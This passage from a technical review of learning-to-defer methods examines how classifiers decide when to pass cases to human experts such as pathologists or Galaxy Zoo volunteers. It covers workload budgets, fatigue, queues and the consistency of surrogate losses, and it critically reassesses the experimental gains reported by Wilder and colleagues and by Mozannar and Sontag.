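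They report that the network approximates the best policy well in their experiments. But learning from yes-or-no decisions loses some information. Suppose on one type of slide, the pathologist's loss is lower than the model's by 0.2 in 60% of cases and higher by 1.0 in the other 40%. With a threshold of 0, the program labels 60% of these slides "ask", so the network outputs 0.6, which favors asking. The model's loss minus the pathologist's averages 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 1.0 = −0.28, so the model should handle these slides itself. A network that predicted the size of the difference would not make this mistake.

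To meet a budget of 20%, an engineer can run the network on a held-out set of cases and set the cut-off at the 80th percentile of the scores. If the network predicts the difference itself, the cut-off should also never fall below zero, because the pathologist should not be sent slides that the model reads better than she does, even when she has time for them.

If a model has fitted its training slides almost perfectly, its loss on them is close to zero and the pathologist seems to have little to add, so a policy trained on those losses would ask too rarely. According to *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024), some methods train the classifier on half of the data and use the other half to learn where it makes mistakes, but splitting the data can introduce randomness into both parts. This would be a particular problem for a set as small as CAMELYON16.

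### Evidence on recalibrated cut-offs

Geifman and El-Yaniv measured how far a fixed cut-off can miss a budget. Their network, SelectiveNet, outputs a prediction and a selection score between 0 and 1 that determines whether it answers. An engineer sets a target coverage, the share of cases the network should answer. Training penalises the network if the average selection score falls below the target, and in use the network answers when the score is above 0.5. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For comparison, they used the training cases to set a cut-off on an ordinary classifier's highest class probability.

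| Target coverage | SelectiveNet with a cut-off at 0.5 | Ordinary classifier with a confidence cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 77.3% | 60.2% |
| 75% | 80.2% | 64.2% |
| 85% | 85.3% | 72.1% |
| 95% | 91.0% | 82.3% |

SelectiveNet missed the target by 3.6 percentage points on average, and the ordinary classifier missed it by 12. With a target of 95%, SelectiveNet rejected 9% of the photographs instead of 5%. In a deferral system, even this small miss would give the humans nearly twice the planned workload.

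Geifman and El-Yaniv expect such misses because a model that meets its target on training data may not meet it on new data, especially if the network is large. Rounding could also cause them. If the selection output were 0.6 for every case, the average would meet a 60% target, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the model would answer every case.

Their remedy is the quantile method described above. It needs no labels, only a set of new inputs. They also give a bound on the remaining error. With n held-out cases, the real coverage is within

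√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the target with probability at least 1 − δ. For a 95% guarantee, 1,000 cases give a margin of 4.3 percentage points and 10,000 give 1.4. With only 127 slides, the margin would be 12 points, so a planned workload of 20% could turn out to be anywhere from 8% to 32%.

Recalibration makes the workload predictable, but it can make a jointly trained model less accurate if the cut-off moves far. Okati and colleagues show why in a synthetic test with 72 cases, where the model could fit only one type of curve but the data followed two. A model trained to answer every case had an average squared error of 0.0053, which fell to 0.0020 when humans took the cases that suited them best. A model trained jointly with its own policy for sending cases to humans reached 0.0009. When the jointly trained model was paired with the other model's policy, the error rose to 0.0031. Joint training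 had sacrificed the model's accuracy on cases that humans were going to handle, and the mismatched policy sent those cases back to the model.

An engineer who raises the cut-off to save the pathologist's time does something similar. Retraining for the new budget is safer than changing the cut-off alone.

### Making the weights strict during training

Another approach is to get the weight close to 0 or 1 during training, so that rounding changes it less. Lowering the temperature does not always achieve this. If the weight q is the sigmoid of s/τ, the network can compensate for a lower temperature τ by shrinking its score s. A score of −0.85 gives q = 0.3 at a temperature of 1, and a score of −0.085 gives the same weight at 0.1. The combined loss still has its minimum at q = 0.3, so training does not push the weight to 0 or 1.

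As the temperature falls, random draws with the Concrete relaxation approach strict yes-or-no decisions. The combined loss then turns into the averaged loss, and wrong one-hot human answers again have enormous losses. Lowering the temperature closes the gap between training and use by removing the smoothness that led Wilder and colleagues to choose the combined loss.

The evidence comes from other tasks. Havrylov and Titov saw success drop when they replaced soft symbols with strict ones, so the gap can reduce performance, although a query policy has only two options and may lose less. Jang and colleagues lowered the temperature during training, but not far enough to make the choices strict.

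An engineer could also add a penalty such as λ · q(1 − q), which is largest at one half and zero at both ends. In the running example with the 65% pathologist, this produces a strict decision, but the wrong one. As λ rises from 0 to 0.3, the best weight falls from 0.3 to 0, at which point the system never asks her. The weight cannot move to 1 instead, because her wrong answers would then have an infinite loss. The closest experimental evidence also gives little support for such a penalty, since Shayer and colleagues got better results with the opposite one, which penalizes probabilities close to 0 and 1.

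### Model confidence instead of a learned output

Some researchers drop the learned selection output after training and use the classifier's highest class probability instead. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's experiments on CIFAR-10, the learned output seemed better. After recalibration, SelectiveNet had an error rate of 0.86% at 80% coverage, against 1.05% for an ordinary classifier that selected by confidence. At 70% coverage, the rates were 0.32% and 0.42%.

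*Towards Better Selective Classification*, a later paper, disputes the explanation. It argues that training with a selection output makes the classifier generalise better, but that the selection output itself adds little. In its experiments, selecting cases by the classifier's own scores gave better results than using the selection output, at every coverage level and on every dataset.

Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*, suggest why the learned output does badly. SelectiveNet learns to give high selection scores to low-loss training cases and low scores to high-loss ones. Late in training, the classifier gets almost every training case right, so the network has few difficult cases to learn from. With a cut-off of 0.5, they found that SelectiveNet accepted some photographs the classifier was unsure about and rejected others it was confident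 about.

One paper argues that confidence alone is not enough, because networks are often overconfident. It keeps the selection output and adds a penalty for the squared gap between that output and the highest class probability. It reports better results than SelectiveNet on three image datasets.

All of this evidence concerns models that decline to answer, where only the model's accuracy matters. Learning to defer compares the model's accuracy with the human's, and the model's confidence estimates only the first. In the example of ten slides above, choosing by confidence selected two on which the pathologist was little help. An engineer could still use the model's calibrated confidence to estimate its accuracy and train a separate predictor to estimate the human's.

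### Limits for each person

A team needs a limit for each person as well as an overall budget, because each person can take only so many cases, and that number changes with shifts and days off. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, built DeCCaF, a fraud detection system that receives these limits when it assigns cases, not during training. One model estimates the probability of fraud. Another estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about a case, and it can learn from records in which only one analyst reviewed each case. A solver then searches for the assignment with the lowest expected cost that respects every limit.

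The solver is needed because the best person for one case may be needed more on another. Suppose two analysts can take one case each. On case 1, the first analyst is right 95% of the time and the second 90%. On case 2, the figures are 90% and 50%. A system that assigns the cases in order gives case 1 to the first analyst and case 2 to the second, for an expected 1.45 correct answers. Swapping the analysts raises this to 1.80.

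Alves and colleagues also argue against joint training in such settings. A jointly trained classifier performs worst on the cases that would normally be handed to analysts, and it has to answer those cases itself if several analysts are absent. DeCCaF trains its classifier separately on all cases, which loses the benefit of specialisation but makes the classifier a more dependable fallback.

DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average in tests with different teams of nine simulated analysts, and it never did significantly worse than the other methods. The analysts' errors depended on the features of the case. This made them more realistic than the usual simulated analysts, which are often perfect on some classes and guess on the rest, but the tests involved no real people.

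### Humans who tire

A fixed cut-off also assumes that a human is equally accurate all day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. If a model is right 88% of the time on a type of image and a radiologist's accuracy falls from 95% to 85% over the day, a system that isn't penalized for asking should ask her early in the day but not late.

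The paper tests two ways to build this into the policy. One trains a separate deferral score for each position in the sequence of cases. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next. The network's input includes whether the human's last checked answer was right. The paper compares both with an ordinary deferral system that ignores time.

On CIFAR-10, the simulated humans followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators. For one whose accuracy fell sharply after the 30th image, both methods raised the system's accuracy from 90.4% to almost 94%. The gains for the other two were about 2 points and 1 point. When the researchers replayed the annotators' real answers, the gains from the recurrent network were similar, but with only 200 answers per person, the smallest gain could not be distinguished from zero.

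Most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern of decline. Hiding the human's results from the recurrent network reduced performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when accuracy dropped suddenly in a way that was absent from the training data.

The two methods also beat the ordinary system on chest X-rays and hate speech, but the humans were simulated. For the X-rays, the researchers made the decline larger than the one found in a study of radiologists so that they could tell the methods apart. These results show that a policy can adapt to changes in the human, but not how much a hospital would gain.

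In those simulations, the person's accuracy depends on the time, not on how many cases they have answered. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model accuracy as depending on accumulated workload, so each query makes the human slightly less reliable on later cases. A rule that compares the model and the human on one case at a time does not account for this. Their system, FALCON, uses reinforcement learning to plan over the whole sequence within a budget. They report that it beats earlier methods across budgets and works for people whose fatigue patterns were not in the training data.

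### Humans with a queue

A quantile cut-off controls the average workload, but even reviewers who never tire can fall behind when cases arrive in bursts or colleagues are away. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) studies content moderation in which deferred posts wait in a queue for a changing number of reviewers, so sending one post for review delays others.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* derives the best rule for a language model that can pass questions to experts who are always right. For each confidence level, the model has some accuracy, and the system defers if that accuracy is below

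1 − (marginal cost of deferral / cost of a wrong answer)

The marginal cost includes the review itself and the extra waiting that one more question causes, so the threshold falls as the queue grows.

In the paper's main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question, and the experts finish a question in 35% of rounds. For the last round, the formulas give a threshold of 0.69 with an empty queue, 0.52 with two questions waiting, and 0.35 with four. An answer with an accuracy of 60% should therefore go to an expert when the queue is empty but not when two questions are waiting. In earlier rounds, the thresholds cannot exceed 0.69, because a new question may also delay later ones.

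In simulations with real language-model answers, when experts were slow to respond, methods that accounted for the queue generally did much better than those that ignored it. Accounting for the queue brought no benefit when experts answered every question before the next one arrived.

The experiments also tested treating the model's confidence as its true accuracy. Confidence was the share of 20 generated answers that agreed. This worked fairly well on two sets of mathematics problems. On medical exam questions, even unanimous answers were right only 79% of the time for one model and 68% for a smaller one. Trusting the confidence on these questions led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best learning method.

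A system that learns these accuracies while in use sees the right answer only for questions it defers. If it overestimates the model's accuracy at some confidence level, it stops deferring those questions and gets no answers that would reveal the mistake. The paper's algorithm therefore uses a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until it has enough reviews. The reverse problem arises when humans tire. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* notes that a system that rarely asks a human cannot detect when that human has recovered, and suggests sending an occasional case to check.

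## How much did soft joint training gain in experiments?

In 2020, Wilder and colleagues compared joint training with fixed training on two real datasets. The gains ranged from none to a 73% reduction in loss, depending on the dataset and model size. Their study is still the main experimental evidence for the combined-prediction loss and the joint value-of-information method.

### Two tasks and four methods

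Volunteers in the Galaxy Zoo project sort images of galaxies. Wilder and colleagues used 10,000 images for training and 4,000 for testing, with five possible classes. Their models used visual features that earlier researchers had extracted. The human answer h was one volunteer's label, and the truth y was the consensus of more than 30 volunteers.

The CAMELYON16 experiment used the 127 slides that the panel of pathologists had judged under time pressure, with models pretrained on another 270 slides that the panel had not judged. The network that marked suspicious image patches followed the method of the highest-scoring challenge entries, so the model was strong enough to rival the pathologists.

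The experiments covered four methods: a fixed and a joint version of each of two designs. In the discriminative design, networks output the prediction and the soft query weight directly. In the value-of-information design, the system calculates the weight from its three probability models. All the networks were small, with either one layer and no hidden units or two layers with 20 to 100 hidden units.

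The experiments measured total loss, which is the error rate plus the cost of the queries, for query costs between 0 and 0.2. Suppose a system makes errors on 2% of all images and asks about 20% of all images, at a cost of 0.1 per query. Its total loss is 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.04. Cutting queries to 16% with the same number of errors would lower the loss by 10%, to 0.036. A reduction in total loss can therefore come from fewer errors, fewer queries or both, and the paper's percentages don't separate the two.

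### Gains by model size

The table shows how much lower the joint value-of-information model's loss was than the fixed model's. The minimum, average and maximum are over the different query costs, and a negative number means the joint model did worse. In the rows marked "unequal costs", a missed cancer counts twice as much as a false alarm.

| Task | Layers | Hidden units | Minimum (%) | Average (%) | Maximum (%) |
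|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo | 1 | none | 21.8 | 38.9 | 73.3 |
| Galaxy Zoo | 2 | 50 | 2.13 | 9.02 | 14.0 |
| Galaxy Zoo | 2 | 100 | −1.05 | 8.89 | 13.5 |
| CAMELYON16 | 1 | none | −3.10 | 4.51 | 10.4 |
| CAMELYON16, unequal costs | 1 | none | −1.26 | 5.13 | 15.2 |
| CAMELYON16 | 2 | 20 | 0.30 | 1.82 | 2.65 |
| CAMELYON16, unequal costs | 2 | 20 | −0.80 | 1.91 | 4.85 |
| CAMELYON16 | 2 | 50 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 2.31 |
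| CAMELYON16, unequal costs | 2 | 50 | −0.67 | 1.70 | 2.28 |

Wilder and colleagues conclude that joint training helps most when a model has limited capacity. The value-of-information results fit that conclusion well. On Galaxy Zoo, the average gain fell from 38.9% with one layer to about 9% with two, although doubling the hidden units from 50 to 100 made almost no difference. On CAMELYON16 with equal costs, the gain fell from 4.51% to 1.82% and then to almost zero.

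The results for the discriminative design are mixed. On CAMELYON16, joint training reduced the loss by up to 20% with one layer and up to 15% with two layers of 20 units, while the two methods tied with 50 units. But on Galaxy Zoo, the reduction was 10–15% with one layer and 29% with two, the opposite of what the capacity explanation predicts. The paper does not comment on this conflict.

The percentages also make the differences look larger than they are. In Wilder and colleagues' plots, the two-layer value-of-information models have total losses of roughly 0.03 to 0.04 on Galaxy Zoo, so a 9% reduction is about 0.003, or three fewer errors per 1,000 images. The plots omit the one-layer models because their losses were too different to fit on the same scale. The 73% reduction may therefore be an improvement on a very weak starting point, and the paper doesn't show whether a jointly trained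 one-layer model could match an ordinary two-layer one.

### Doubling the cost of a missed cancer

Missing a cancer usually does more harm than raising a false alarm, so Wilder and colleagues repeated the CAMELYON16 experiment with the penalty for false negatives doubled. They report that the gap between joint and fixed training grew. Two-layer discriminative models that had performed equally well now differed by up to 10%.

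One possible reason is that nearly all the pathologists' errors were missed cancers. In the challenge, the panel correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy slides but found only 63% of the cancers. Doubling the penalty for a missed cancer almost doubles the average pathologist's loss, from about 0.15 to 0.29, so a model that catches the cancers pathologists miss becomes more valuable.

The effect is less clear for the value-of-information design. The paper reports a gain of up to 4.8% under unequal costs and contrasts it with an earlier tie, but in its table the gain is for networks with 20 hidden units and the tie is for networks with 50. For networks of the same size, the average gain rose from 1.82% to 1.91% with 20 units and from 0.03% to 1.70% with 50. The maximum gain for the larger networks hardly changed.

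Even the 0.03% average is doubtful and may be a misprint. With a minimum of zero and a maximum of 2.31%, an average that low would require testing more than 50 different query costs, with the methods tied at almost all of them.

### Where the errors moved

The total loss doesn't show whether the joint models complemented the humans, so Wilder and colleagues also examined individual types of case. On CAMELYON16, they fitted a decision tree, which splits cases into regions by simple rules, to find where the pathologists went wrong. Two features of the slides were enough to identify a region with 10% of the cases but over 68% of the human errors.

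In that region, the fixed value-of-information model had an error rate of 0.29, while the joint model made no errors. The joint model did worse than the fixed one in another region, where the pathologists were almost perfect. Joint training is meant to produce this pattern of errors.

However, 10% of 127 slides is only about 13, so an error rate of 0.29 corresponds to about four slides. The researchers also chose the region because human errors clustered there, which tends to exaggerate the clustering in a small dataset. The whole shift reduced the total loss by 2%, which is close to the best result for this network size. The table gives an average gain of 0.03% for the same size.

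The Galaxy Zoo analysis uses many more cases. It used two-layer networks with 50 hidden units and a query cost of 0.1. The most common class, with over 70% of the images, was easy for the model. Compared with the fixed system, the joint one asked the human less often about this class and more often about the classes that were hard for the model. The human-machine team made fewer errors on two of the rarer classes and no more on the common one.

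On one of those rarer classes, the joint model alone made more errors than the fixed model, yet the joint team made fewer. Wilder and colleagues argue that the small increase in queries was not enough to explain this, so the joint system must have become better at choosing which galaxies in that class to ask about. This is probably their best evidence that the model and the policy had adapted to each other.

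### How strong is the evidence?

According to the paper, the joint models "uniformly outperform or tie their fixed counterparts". But five of the nine rows in the table have a negative minimum, so the joint model did slightly worse at some query costs. It is reasonable to call a 1% or 3% loss a tie with so little data, but by that standard most of the average gains on CAMELYON16 are also ties.

On Galaxy Zoo, all the differences between fixed and joint models were statistically significant (p < 0.001). The same was true of the discriminative models on CAMELYON16, but some differences between the value-of-information models on CAMELYON16 were not significant. Wilder and colleagues say that the larger ones "approach significance" and give p < 0.15 as an example, which is well above the usual threshold of 0.05. They took this value from the query cost with the largest difference, which makes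 the result look stronger than it is.

One slide out of 127 changes the error rate by 0.008. The two-layer value-of-information models had a total loss of around 0.15 under equal costs, so one slide changes that loss by about 5%, which is more than the largest gain from joint training for any of those models. The paper doesn't explain how the 127 slides were divided between training and testing, and with a smaller test set each slide would change the error rate even more.

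The joint models could also have benefited from how the researchers chose them. For each query cost, they kept the best of several trained versions, but they don't say whether they used the test data or separate data to pick it. If they used the test data, some of the gain comes from picking a version that happened to do well on that data. On CAMELYON16, a version that got one more slide right by chance would gain about as much as joint training did on average. Luck matters less on Galaxy Zoo, which has 4,000 test images, but the two-layer gains of about 0.003 still amount to only about 12 images.

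These comparisons measure joint training against fixed training. They don't isolate the effect of the soft loss, because the paper has no results for a joint model trained with the averaged loss or with strict decisions. The value-of-information gains are especially hard to interpret because that algorithm, as printed, keeps the soft weight close to one half. Its gains may therefore come from training the networks on a blended prediction rather than from learning better query decisions.

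A replication could settle some of this, but none seems to have appeared by 2026. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) compares seven methods that all have public code, which this method appears to lack. Mozannar and Sontag's CIFAR-10 experiment can't substitute for a replication because it tested the averaged loss, and the good results for RealizableSurrogate can't either because it computes the query weight differently.

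### People who know they are being asked

Wilder and colleagues used answers from real people, an advance on the simulated decision-makers of Madras and colleagues. But those people answered before any system existed to select cases for them. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) criticized the study for this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* and tested whether people answer differently once they work with such a system.

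Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 people online to judge whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. Each person saw 80 photographs that a model had deferred, selected so that the model would have been right on half of them. Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no information about the model, and 61.9% of the time with a message that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took the message as a sign of a difficult photograph and concentrated harder.

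Showing the model's prediction had the opposite effect. On photographs that the model got wrong, participants who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% under the other conditions. A log of earlier answers can show that the same photographs are difficult for humans and models, but not how people will react to a message that wasn't shown when those answers were collected.

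The effects of message wording are large compared with some of the gains from joint training. If a system sends 20% of its cases to people, a change of 3.5 percentage points in their accuracy changes the team's error rate by 0.007. The two-layer value-of-information models gained about 0.003 from joint training on Galaxy Zoo. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that wording could matter more than the choice of training method.

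A query policy also changes the mix of cases that people see. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods, including RealizableSurrogate, on chest X-rays. About 3% of the training images showed a pneumothorax (collapsed lung). When the methods deferred roughly 10% of all cases, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the pneumothorax cases. If pneumothorax were as common in the test images as in the training images, it would appear in 12–15% of the cases the radiologist receives.

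One experiment tested whether the proportion of smooth galaxies affects accuracy. In it, 226 people classified 150 deferred Galaxy Zoo images as smooth or not smooth. One group saw equal numbers of each, a second saw 90% smooth galaxies, and a third saw 10%. All the images came from the same pool.

| Share of smooth galaxies | Accuracy on smooth galaxies |
|---|---|
| 10% | 79% |
| 50% | 72% |
| 90% | 62% |

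People were therefore worse at recognising smooth galaxies when most of the galaxies were smooth. Across both classes, average accuracy was 75% with an even mix and about 65% in each of the other groups, though the overall difference between groups was not statistically significant in the researchers' model. A follow-up analysis suggests that people expected both answers to come up regularly. In the uneven groups, the longer they had given the same answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched. Pesenti and colleagues don't consider this explanation proven, but they suggest telling people that the mix of cases may be uneven.

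In the 2020 results, the joint system asked less often about the most common type of galaxy, so its volunteers would have seen a different mix of galaxies from the one in the log. Their accuracy could have been higher or lower than was assumed in the experiment.

For pathologists, time may matter more. The CAMELYON16 panel spent about two hours on 129 slides, less than a minute per slide. A pathologist with no time limit took 30 hours and found 94% of the cancers, compared with the panel's 63%. If a system sent a pathologist only one slide in five and she kept the same hours, she could spend five times as long on each. The logged answers would then understate her accuracy, and a policy trained on them would ask her too rarely.

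Logs have a further limit when a decision affects the outcome. A diagnosis doesn't change whether a slide contains cancer, so a program can score the human's answer and the model's against the same truth. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) considers decisions such as setting the interest rate on a small loan. The lender's records contain the profit or loss only at the rate it offered. If the model would have offered a different rate, the program has to estimate the result from similar loans, which is impossible if the lender always offered the same rate to customers of that kind.

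Gao and colleagues also warn that cases may change after training, for example when customers start to behave differently. The model may then perform badly without the query policy detecting it, because the log contains few cases of the new kind. They propose adding a separate detector for unfamiliar cases and sending those cases to a human, who may adapt better than the model.

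## Does a low softened loss guarantee the right decisions?

Every soft method trains on a surrogate loss, which is easier to minimise than the loss that matters. The two losses may be lowest at different points, so even a system that fully minimises the surrogate may ask about the wrong slides.

Mozannar and Sontag work out what the right decisions are when asking is free. Among slides with the same features x, the model can do no better than name the most common label. The system should therefore defer when the human is right at least as often as that label occurs:

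P(human is right | x) ≥ max over y of P(y | x)

If 90% of the slides of some type show cancer, the system should send them only to a pathologist who reads at least 90% of them correctly.

### Two kinds of guarantee

A surrogate loss is consistent if minimising it over all possible functions leads to this ideal rule. Real models cannot represent every function; a linear classifier, for example, can draw only straight boundaries. Realizable consistency is a guarantee for the limited class of functions being used. If some model and policy in that class make no errors as a team, minimising a realizable-consistent loss over the class gives an error-free team.

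A loss can be consistent without being realizable consistent, and vice versa. Suppose a pathologist reads one group of slides perfectly and a straight line separates the classes in the rest. For linear models, realizable consistency guarantees an error-free team in this case, but consistency guarantees nothing. If both the pathologist and every available model misclassify certain slides, no team can be error-free, and realizable consistency no longer guarantees anything.

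### Why the averaged loss can pick the worse reader

The loss that Mozannar and Sontag criticise is

(1 − q) · (−ln p) + q · e

where p is the model's probability for the true label, and e is 1 if the human is wrong and 0 if she is right. They call it a mixture-of-experts loss and present it as an extension of the loss of Madras and colleagues to more than two classes.

The softened loss is provably realizable-consistent if multiplying a function's scores by a constant always gives another function of the same kind, as it does for linear models and neural networks. Multiplying an error-free team's scores by ever larger constants moves its soft weights towards 0 or 1 and its loss towards zero. A team that makes errors cannot bring its loss close to zero, because the loss on each error is at least 0.35.

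The same loss is not consistent. Whatever the value of q, the model's part of the loss is lowest when its output matches the true label probabilities. If those are 0.9 and 0.1, the average log loss is

−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325

Training then compares this number with the human's error rate to set q. If the pathologist is wrong 20% of the time, 0.2 is below 0.325, so q moves to 1 and she reads all of these slides. The model would have been wrong on only 10% of them, so asking her doubles the errors.

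With unlimited data and no restriction on the functions, the mistake is always in this direction, because the average log loss is never lower than the error rate. The table lists both for two classes, along with the factor that would make them equal.

| Model's error rate | Average log loss | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 0.199 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.325 | 0.31 |
| 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.40 |
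| 0.30 | 0.611 | 0.49 |

The middle column also gives the highest human error rate at which minimising the loss still favours asking. If the model is wrong on 30% of slides, minimising the loss would mean sending them even to a person who is wrong half the time.

Multiplying the model's loss by a single constant does not correct the comparison for every type of slide. With a factor of 0.31, the comparison is right when the model's error rate is 0.1. When the error rate is 0.3, the rescaled loss is only 0.19, so the system would not ask a pathologist with an error rate of 0.25, although she is better than the model. With more than two classes, rescaling can fail even when the model's error rate is the same everywhere. If two of the five galaxy types have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the model's error rate is 0.4 and its average log loss is 0.67. If one type has a probability of 0.6 and the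 other four have 0.1 each, the error rate is still 0.4 but the loss is 1.23.

Madras and colleagues score both the model and the human with log loss, so the two losses use the same unit, but this doesn't guarantee the ideal rule either. Suppose a pathologist is certain and right on half of the slides of some type and guesses on the other half, giving each label a probability of 0.5. Her error rate is 0.25 and her average log loss is 0.35. If a model is wrong on 20% of these slides and has an average log loss of 0.50, the system asks her even though the model is right more often.

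The log loss causes the problem, not the soft weight. Mozannar and Sontag note that counting the classifier's actual errors would make the loss consistent, but would also remove the derivatives that training needs. Pugnana and colleagues use a smooth alternative, 1 − p, as their error measure. On the slides with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average of 1 − p reaches its minimum of 0.1, the true error rate, when the model puts all its probability on cancer. Using 1 − p in the averaged loss would therefore give the right comparison.

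The drawback of training on 1 − p is that the model would learn slowly from its worst errors. With two classes, the derivative of 1 − p with respect to the model's score has size p(1 − p), which is only about 0.01 when the model gives the truth a probability of 0.01. The derivative of log loss has size 0.99 at the same point.

### Too few questions on CIFAR-10

Mozannar and Sontag's CIFAR-10 experiments show the opposite failure. Their simulated human was always right on the first k of the ten classes and guessed at random on the rest. When k was 7 or lower, the system trained with the mixture-of-experts loss almost never deferred, and its accuracy stayed at 90.4%, about the same as an ordinary classifier's. With k at 7, the system trained with their own loss reached 96.5%.

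With k at 8 or 9, the system did defer midway through training but had stopped by the end. The best versions from the middle of training were 94.5% and 95.1% accurate, compared with 97.3% and 97.7% for Mozannar and Sontag's own loss. Even in those versions, the classifier was only about 3 percentage points more accurate on the images the system did not defer than on all images. Mozannar and Sontag conclude that the policy depended only on the human's loss, not the classifier's.

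The network had enough capacity to fit the training images perfectly, so its log loss on them approached zero, although it still got almost 10% of new images wrong. The human's loss stayed the same throughout, so training eventually favoured the classifier everywhere. The system asked too rarely because the training loss understated the error rate on new images, whereas in the example with a log loss of 0.325 it asked too often because the model's loss overstated its error rate.

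This failure comes from overfitting, although Mozannar and Sontag take it as a hint that consistency is crucial. Consistency describes what happens with unlimited data, when a model's loss is no lower on the training images than on new ones. One remedy they suggest, training the classifier and the policy on separate data, addresses overfitting but would not make the loss consistent. Their own loss probably worked better because it rewards deferral whenever the human is right, even on images the classifier has memorised.

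The run also used a slightly different loss from the one in their proof. According to their appendix, they scored the human with log loss too, at 2.30 for a wrong answer and almost 0 for a right one. The explanation is the same for both versions, because the human's loss doesn't shrink during training in either.

### Which loss did better?

Mozannar and Sontag also compared the losses on 200 synthetic datasets, each with two groups of cases. The simulated expert followed the best possible rule for one group, and the classifier and policy were both linear. Training with their loss gave accuracy that was on average 2.01 percentage points higher than with their implementation of the method of Madras and colleagues, with a 95% interval of 0.14 to 4.06. They note that the public code of Madras and colleagues uses the deferral probability itself as the weight, although the paper describes random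 draws.

This result is weaker support for consistency than it seems. The winning loss has a setting, α, that controls how much weight the classifier's training gives to cases the human gets right. The loss is consistent only when α is 1, but the winning version used α = 0. With α at 1, the loss only matched a fixed-training baseline, which the winning version beat by 6.39 points. The inconsistent mixture-of-experts loss therefore seems to have beaten the consistent loss by about 4 points.

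The later benchmark by Mozannar and colleagues covers more datasets. The table shows the accuracy of the whole system on some of them.

| Dataset | Mixture-of-experts loss | Loss of Mozannar and Sontag | RealizableSurrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, error-free team possible | 99.2% | 89.1% | 97.9% |
| Synthetic, no error-free team | 77.4% | 82.8% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-10, simulated human perfect on five classes | 55.0% | 78.5% | 79.5% |
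| CIFAR-10H, real human answers | 95.3% | 96.0% | 96.9% |
| ImageNet-16H, noisiest photographs | 60.4% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Chest X-rays, pneumothorax | 97.8% | 96.3% | 97.6% |

The synthetic results fit the theory well. The mixture-of-experts loss did best where realizable consistency applies and much worse where it doesn't. However, the 99.2% figure conflicts with the earlier result that none of the older methods came close to zero error. The two results may come from different synthetic datasets, but the paper doesn't say so.

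On the other datasets, the mixture-of-experts loss usually performed worse, sometimes by a lot. These results don't show whether inconsistency was the cause. Overfitting, local minima and the scale of the human's loss could all have contributed.

### Does the objection apply to the combined loss?

Wilder and colleagues preferred the combined-prediction loss, although Mozannar and Sontag describe them as using the mixture-of-experts loss of Madras and colleagues. Charusaie and colleagues, who object to the method's heuristic adjustments, also classify it that way. The proof that the mixture-of-experts loss is inconsistent doesn't carry over to the combined-prediction loss. It relies on averaging, which keeps the model's loss separate from the human's, so the best model output doesn't depend on the human. The combined-prediction loss puts the model's and the human's predictions inside one logarithm.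 The following results come from the formula for that loss, assuming that the system repeats the human's answer whenever it asks.

With two classes and no query cost, the combined loss can lead to the ideal rule. As derived earlier, the best blend matches the true probability of cancer after each of the pathologist's answers, provided cancer is more likely after a "cancer" answer than after a "no cancer" answer. The exact cut-off then selects the slides on which asking helps. On the other slides, the label the model prefers is the right one, even though training on the blend distorts the model's probability.

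The result depends on the rounding rule. With either a cut-off of 0.5 or the rule of Wilder and colleagues, the system would never ask the 65% pathologist about slides where the model can only guess. A query cost also breaks the guarantee, because training trades the cost off against log loss instead of accuracy.

Mozannar and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that RealizableSurrogate is consistent. The example of the same pathologist shows that it is not consistent for a human whose answers vary among slides with the same features. RealizableSurrogate has the form of the combined loss, and its system defers when the deferral score is at least as high as every label score. In terms of q, this is the rounding rule of Wilder and colleagues, apart from ties. At the minimum of the loss, deferral gets a weight of 0.30 and each diagnosis gets 0.35. The system therefore answers without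 deferring and is right 50% of the time, when it could have been right 65% of the time by deferring. In practice, Mozannar and colleagues choose the cut-off on validation data, which can correct some of the error.

With more than two classes, the blend usually can't match the true probabilities, as the count for the five galaxy types showed. With K classes, the human can give K different answers, and each leaves K − 1 free probabilities, so there are K(K − 1) numbers to match. The blend has only K adjustable numbers, q and the model's K − 1 free probabilities. The counts are equal for two classes, but for three the blend has 3 numbers to match 6. The blend falls short because its probability for a label the human did not name is always (1 − q) times the model's probability, whichever other label she named.

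Even a perfect match may not lead to the right decision. Suppose q is 0.25 and the model gives three galaxy types probabilities of 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07. The table shows the blended probabilities after each answer a volunteer might give. Suppose these probabilities are all correct.

| Volunteer's answer | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Type 2 | 45% | 50% | 5% |
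| Type 3 | 45% | 25% | 30% |

On some images, volunteers say "type 1" half of the time and "type 2" the other half. They are right on 60% of these images (the average of 70% and 50%), while the model, which always answers "type 1", is right on 57.5%, so the system should ask. On other images, volunteers say "type 1" half of the time and "type 3" the other half. They are right on only 50% of these images, while the model is still right on 57.5%, so the system should not ask.

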